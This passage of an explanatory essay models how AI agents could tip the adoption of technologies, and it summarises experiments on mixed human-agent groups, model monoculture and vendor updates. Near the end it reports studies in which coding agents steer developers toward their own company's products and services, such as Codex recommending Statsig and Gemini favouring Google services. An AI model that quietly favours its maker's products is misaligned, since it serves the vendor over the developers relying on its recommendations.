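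The experiments also suggest what a forecaster would have to measure. Two research teams predicted a threshold before running their experiments, one from the number of past encounters people base their choices on and the other from the ratio of the benefit of changing to the penalty for being out of step. For AI agents, the benefit to a lone user would be fairly easy to measure, for example by giving agents to some staff and comparing their work with that of colleagues without them. The penalty would be harder to measure, though a firm could estimate how many orders it would lose if its agent could deal with only half its suppliers.

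Even with those numbers, adoption figures alone would give little warning of tipping. In Centola's model, when a committed minority makes up 24 per cent of a large group, switching stops after about 7 per cent of the others have switched, but with a minority of 25 per cent it continues past that level until everyone has switched.

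## Groups in which people and AI agents mix

The tipping experiments used groups of only people or only language models, but many real groups will contain both. So far, adoption has mostly meant people and firms taking up agents, but agents can also be among the adopters of something else, such as a payment protocol or a software library.

### Agents that always adopt

Take the earlier worked case again, with *F*(*r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³ and a critical mass of 50 per cent. Suppose that agents now make up a share *a* of the population and always use a certain payment protocol because their developer built it in. Everyone else is a person who responds to the number of users as before and counts an agent as one more user. The rule becomes

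*r*(*t* + 1) = *a* + (1 − *a*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³).

Complete adoption is still a resting point. Factoring it out leaves 2(1 − *a*)*r*² − (1 − *a*)*r* + *a* = 0, with the solutions

*r* = (1 ± √(1 − 8*a*/(1 − *a*))) / 4.

The larger solution is the critical mass. The smaller one is a stable low level, where adoption settles if it starts below the critical mass. The two solutions meet at 25 per cent when *a* is 1/9, or about 11.1 per cent. With more agents than that, the low level no longer exists, and adoption climbs to 100 per cent even if no person uses the protocol at first.

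Agents can also refuse, for example because their developer doesn't let them use a rival's protocol. The curve is symmetrical, so refusing agents raise the critical mass by as much as adopting agents lower it.

| Agents' share of the population (%) | Low level if they always adopt (%) | Critical mass if they always adopt (%) | Critical mass if they always refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
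| 5 | 6 | 44 | 56 |
| 10 | 17 | 33 | 67 |
| Above 11.1 | None | None: everyone adopts | None: adoption falls to zero |

Adoption can appear to stall for a long time in a population just above the 11.1 per cent limit. With 12 per cent agents and no human users at first, adoption rises from 22 to 31 per cent between periods 5 and 16, by less than a percentage point per period. It then speeds up and passes 50 per cent in period 25. An analyst who saw only the slow stretch would probably conclude that adoption had peaked.

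In this calculation every additional agent makes adoption easier. Experiments with mixed groups suggest that real groups are less predictable.

### Describing a shape together

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, ran online sessions with 24 seats, filled by students from Chinese universities and agents running a language model. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired participants at random, and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. The score also set their pay. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

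Agreement in the table is the average similarity between all the sentences written in the last round.

| Agents among 24 participants | Agreement | Change from people alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8.0 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1 |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −14.5 |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. With 3, the agents seem to have moved towards the people's wording, although three are too few to be sure. The final sentences used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 8 or more, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. With 18, the group settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people were less happy with the result.

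Chen and colleagues explain this by two features of the agents. All of them ran the same model, so their sentences were similar before anyone had interacted, and they changed their wording less from round to round than people did, especially in the first 20 rounds. In a questionnaire afterwards, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and more willing if it was close to what the whole group was writing. When most of the group consists of agents, the agents' wording is what the whole group is writing, and the wish to conform outweighs the reluctance to adopt AI wording. In the session with 75 per cent agents, that reluctance seemed to reverse, but only six people took part.

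With 8 agents, neither side gave way enough. Chen and colleagues report that these agents already contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words, but their formula adjusts for group size, so 50 per cent would mean equal influence per head and the agents' lead was moderate.

The researchers then replaced the 8 agents with a smaller version of the same model, and agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The smaller model could not keep its wording consistent, so it pulled people in no particular direction and they converged more easily among themselves. Changing the model had a slightly larger effect than originally adding the 8 agents had. In another variation, instructing the agents to stick to their own wording cut agreement by a further 9.6 per cent.

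Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used an abstract figure, random pairing and a single family of models, and that the shares at which the pattern changes may differ for other models. Judging by the number of people in each condition, each was a single session, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The middle groups may have needed more time, as the smaller minorities did in the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues.

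No single critical mass describes these results. Agents helped groups agree when there were 3 or 18 of them, but not at any number tested in between. A forecaster who had seen only the sessions with 3 and 18 agents would have wrongly predicted that agents also help at the numbers in between.

### Two roads and one warning

The aim of the description game was to agree, but in traffic everyone is late if all the drivers choose the same road. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every morning. Driving a road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly.

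Each morning all the agents received the same message. When it named the road that had been less crowded the day before, their average travel time was 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see this information and switch, which might congest the recommended road. About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

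The warning discouraged the rush it predicted. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes but could cut that to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. Almost no drivers switched, and the pattern still held after 100 rounds. A shared forecast produced this stable outcome, even though the forecast was wrong every morning.

People did well with the same messages. In twelve rooms of 20 people, the average trip took about 62 minutes, whether the room received the warning or a plain report of travel times. Some people nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced.

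Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed rooms of 20, all with the warning.

| Agents in the room | People's average time (minutes) | Agents' average time (minutes) | Room average (minutes) | People taking the recommended road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91 |

The rooms with 15 agents came close to the extreme in which all the agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, with times of 80 and 40 minutes. The room average of 71 minutes was better than the 96 minutes of 20 agents on their own, but only because people had moved to the empty road. They did not know who they were playing against. In rooms where a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63 per cent were.

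Threshold models assume that each adopter makes the next one more likely. In the road game, people did the opposite of what the agents did, because a road gets worse as more drivers use it. Something similar might limit the adoption of agents. If most shopping agents try to book the same discounted hotel rooms, people who book by hand may find better deals elsewhere and have less reason to get an agent. This is a guess based on the road game, and nobody seems to have tested it with real purchases.

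The size of the effect depended on the model. The main experiments used GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the warning still made traffic worse, but the agents no longer locked onto one road. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the recommended road, but the warning delayed them by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively.

Ezaki and colleagues list several other limits. The prompts asked every agent to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged the avoidance. The all-human and all-agent groups did not play at the same time or for the same rewards. In the mixed study, rooms that needed more people filled first, and the researchers completed some rooms after seeing early results. They did not test agents running different models in the same room.

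### When the AI label made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that people's behaviour barely changed when they believed that one group member was an AI. They used a public goods game in which three people and a simple computer program each received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four players, so each token a player put in returned only 0.375 tokens to that player but 1.5 to the group as a whole.

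The fourth player was a program that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI. Contributions differed by 0.4 tokens on average between these groups, and the data rule out a difference of more than 5. The program's strategy made no clear difference either. People mostly responded to what they and their group had given in the previous round.

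The program was one of four group members, and players saw only the total, so nobody could tell what it had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues expect that an AI whose actions people could identify, or a group with more AI members, might produce a different result. About one in five participants doubted the description of the group, but excluding them did not change the finding. Every group included a program, so the study tests the effect of the AI label rather than the effect of adding an AI.

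Together with the other two experiments, this suggests that agents change a group more when people can see what each one does or feel its effects, and when several of them behave alike. No single study has varied both factors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Correlated choices

The agents that locked onto one road all ran on the same AI model. Standard threshold models draw each member's threshold independently, which is reasonable for people who differ in income, habits and opinions but may be a poor assumption for thousands of copies of the same software.

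In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how alike the choices are by asking 301 people and 16 language models to answer twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. The table gives the chance that two independent answers matched. For the models, both answers came from the same model.

| Condition | People (%) | Language models (%) |
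|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14 | 58 |
| Reward for matching | 31 | 72 |
| Reward for differing | 4 | 27 |

Two different models still gave the same answer 36 per cent of the time when nothing was at stake, so using several vendors reduces the problem but does not remove it. The models were better at giving different answers when the prompt told them to write a long list and pick one at random, but people were still better at it.

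Correlation between agents' thresholds could make the outcomes of a cascade far more extreme. In Granovetter's city, about 37 per cent of random crowds contain no instigator. If each crowd instead consisted of 100 copies of one model, all sharing a single threshold drawn from the same city, 99 per cent of crowds would contain no instigator, and in the remaining 1 per cent all 100 copies would act at once. The average number of instigators per crowd would be one in both cases.

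Correlation also makes total adoption harder to forecast, even in large groups, where individual differences usually average out. If 1,000 firms each have a 30 per cent chance of adopting a tool this year and decide independently, about 300 will adopt, with a standard deviation of 14. If the correlation between any two decisions is 0.2 (an invented figure), the average is still 300 but the standard deviation is 205.

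A shared threshold can also take over the critical mass of a mixed population. Return to the worked case and let 20 per cent of the population be agents that all adopt once 30 per cent of everyone has adopted. The other 80 per cent are people as before. Below 30 per cent, only people adopt, and

*r*(*t* + 1) = 0.8(3*r*² − 2*r*³),

which is smaller than *r* at every level, so adoption shrinks to zero. From 30 per cent upwards, the agents add their 20 per cent. That is more than the 11.1 per cent needed to carry everyone along, so adoption grows to 100 per cent. The critical mass is therefore exactly 30 per cent. If these agents had thresholds as varied as the people's, it would be 50.

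The same holds wherever the shared threshold lies, because agents that make up 20 per cent of the population are enough to decide the outcome in both directions. If they make up 5 per cent, their shared threshold can move the critical mass only between 44 and 56 per cent, and if they make up 10 per cent, only between 33 and 67 per cent.

Ballestero and colleagues' experiment shows that copies of a model give similar answers to simple questions. The copies would plausibly also share a threshold for adopting a technology if a developer gave them the same instructions, but this is an inference.

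### Thresholds that a vendor can change

People's thresholds probably change slowly and at different times, but when a developer releases a new version of an agent, the threshold of every copy can change overnight. In the example, an update might raise the agents' shared threshold from 30 to 40 per cent when adoption has already reached 35 per cent.

| Period | Adoption if the threshold stays at 30% (%) | Adoption if an update raises it to 40% (%) |
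|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 0.1 |

Even complete adoption could be reversed. If an update made the agents abandon the technology, people would follow them, and adoption would fall from 100 per cent to 48 per cent in five periods and to about 4 per cent in nine. A forecast could therefore be wrong within months even if it was based on correct measurements of everyone's thresholds.

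There is good evidence that updates change what agents choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time and asked AI agents to pick one for a typical customer. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers then repeated part of the experiment with the same products, details and prompt.

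After the AI model was updated from its preview version to its official release, one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points and one washing machine's fell by almost 26. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories. The preview version had slightly avoided products in the top row of the page, while the official release favoured them. Allouah and colleagues call such an update a demand shock, a sudden change in what buyers want that has nothing to do with the products.

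By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which come from other companies, behaved almost the same in late September 2025 as in early August. The simulated shop had no customers with known tastes, and a real shopper's instructions would probably reduce the swings. When the prompt described the customer as price-sensitive, price mattered much more, though position on the page still had an effect.

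These agents did not know what other buyers were choosing, so the study measured changes in taste, not thresholds. The road game comes a little closer to measuring thresholds. Agents running the newer model GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. They averaged 92 minutes with the plain recommendation, compared with 64 for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. The change of model and settings thus altered how agents reacted to what they expected others to do. No study seems to have measured an agent's threshold for adopting a technology before and after an update, so the shift in critical mass shown in the table remains an inference.

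### Agents that choose tools and suppliers

When a developer tells a coding agent to "add caching" (storing results so a program doesn't have to recompute them), the agent often decides whether to use a product for this and which one. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports a test of such decisions. Amplifying sells private versions of these tests to makers of developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

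One study ran Claude Code with Anthropic's model Fable 5 on four small starter projects, using prompts that named no tool. The agent chose GitHub Actions in all 55 of its picks for running automated tests and releases, and Stripe in all 21 of its picks for payments. It wrote its own code instead of using a product in 21.4 per cent of all picks, compared with 11 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. Fable 5 wrote its own cache 57 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. The most common choice differed from that in Amplifying's original study in six of nineteen categories.

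Those changes came from the models, since the prompts and projects stayed the same. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study plan, cites earlier work with a similar result. The libraries Claude Code recommended changed when a release included a new model, but not when one changed only the surrounding tool.

Agents from different companies also choose differently. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those it was to write the code themselves. Codex recommended Statsig, a testing service that OpenAI had bought, in 27 per cent of answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), and Claude Code never did. Claude Code recommended Bun, a programming tool that Anthropic had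 bought, in 63 per cent of answers about such tools, against 13 per cent for Codex. Amplifying notes that training data and the amount of documentation could also explain these gaps.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*. They gave 13 models 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or transcribing speech, that several cloud companies' services could handle equally well. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of these services, and three came from companies without such ties. Comparing the two groups helps separate a preference for a provider's own or affiliated service from a general tendency to choose popular services.

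Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference for their own company's services. The largest gap, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 18.8 percentage points. It grew to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent and built a project of ten files. When that agent used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3 per cent of its choices in later files that had no technical need to match. To check whether the first choice caused the later ones, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that already used a particular company's service. The models mostly used that company's services in the later files, especially when the company was their own.

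An agent's early choices influence its later ones, at least in the benchmark. Catal and colleagues warn that they measured what the code contained, not why, and that they did not test whether developers accept such choices or how hard they would be to reverse.

Coding agents working on existing projects seem to rarely add new libraries and mostly use the ones the developers already chose. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to public projects. Only 1.3 per cent added a new library to the project's list of required software. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries in all, far more variety than earlier single-prompt tests would suggest.

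Much of the variety among newly added libraries came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. Agents therefore probably have the most power to choose suppliers in new projects, which on GitHub are also the most likely to use agents. Amplifying's starter projects were of this kind. But Twist and Zhang's data end in November 2025, and agents may choose more freely now.

In a threshold model, people and agents would respond to different information. A developer picking a library can look at what colleagues use today. An agent that doesn't search the web relies on its training data, which reflect what people used months or years earlier, and its choices can shift when a new model replaces it. Popularity would then feed back into adoption in steps, one for each release. The changes between models have been measured, but this feedback is an inference, and Amplifying's results suggest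 that popularity only partly explains agents' choices. Whenever Fable 5 wrote its own cache, it added a note naming Redis, a widely used caching product, as the later replacement.

An agent's preference could still matter a great deal for a product that needs other users. Suppose two coding agents each set up half of all new projects, and one picks its own company's product 27 per cent of the time while the other never does. That product enters 13.5 per cent of new projects without any developer comparing it with rivals. In the worked case, committed adopters making up 11.1 per cent of the population were enough to remove the low level of adoption and carry everyone else along. A payment protocol or a format for exchanging data might gain such a cascade, but Statsig would not, because the value of feature flags depends little on other users.
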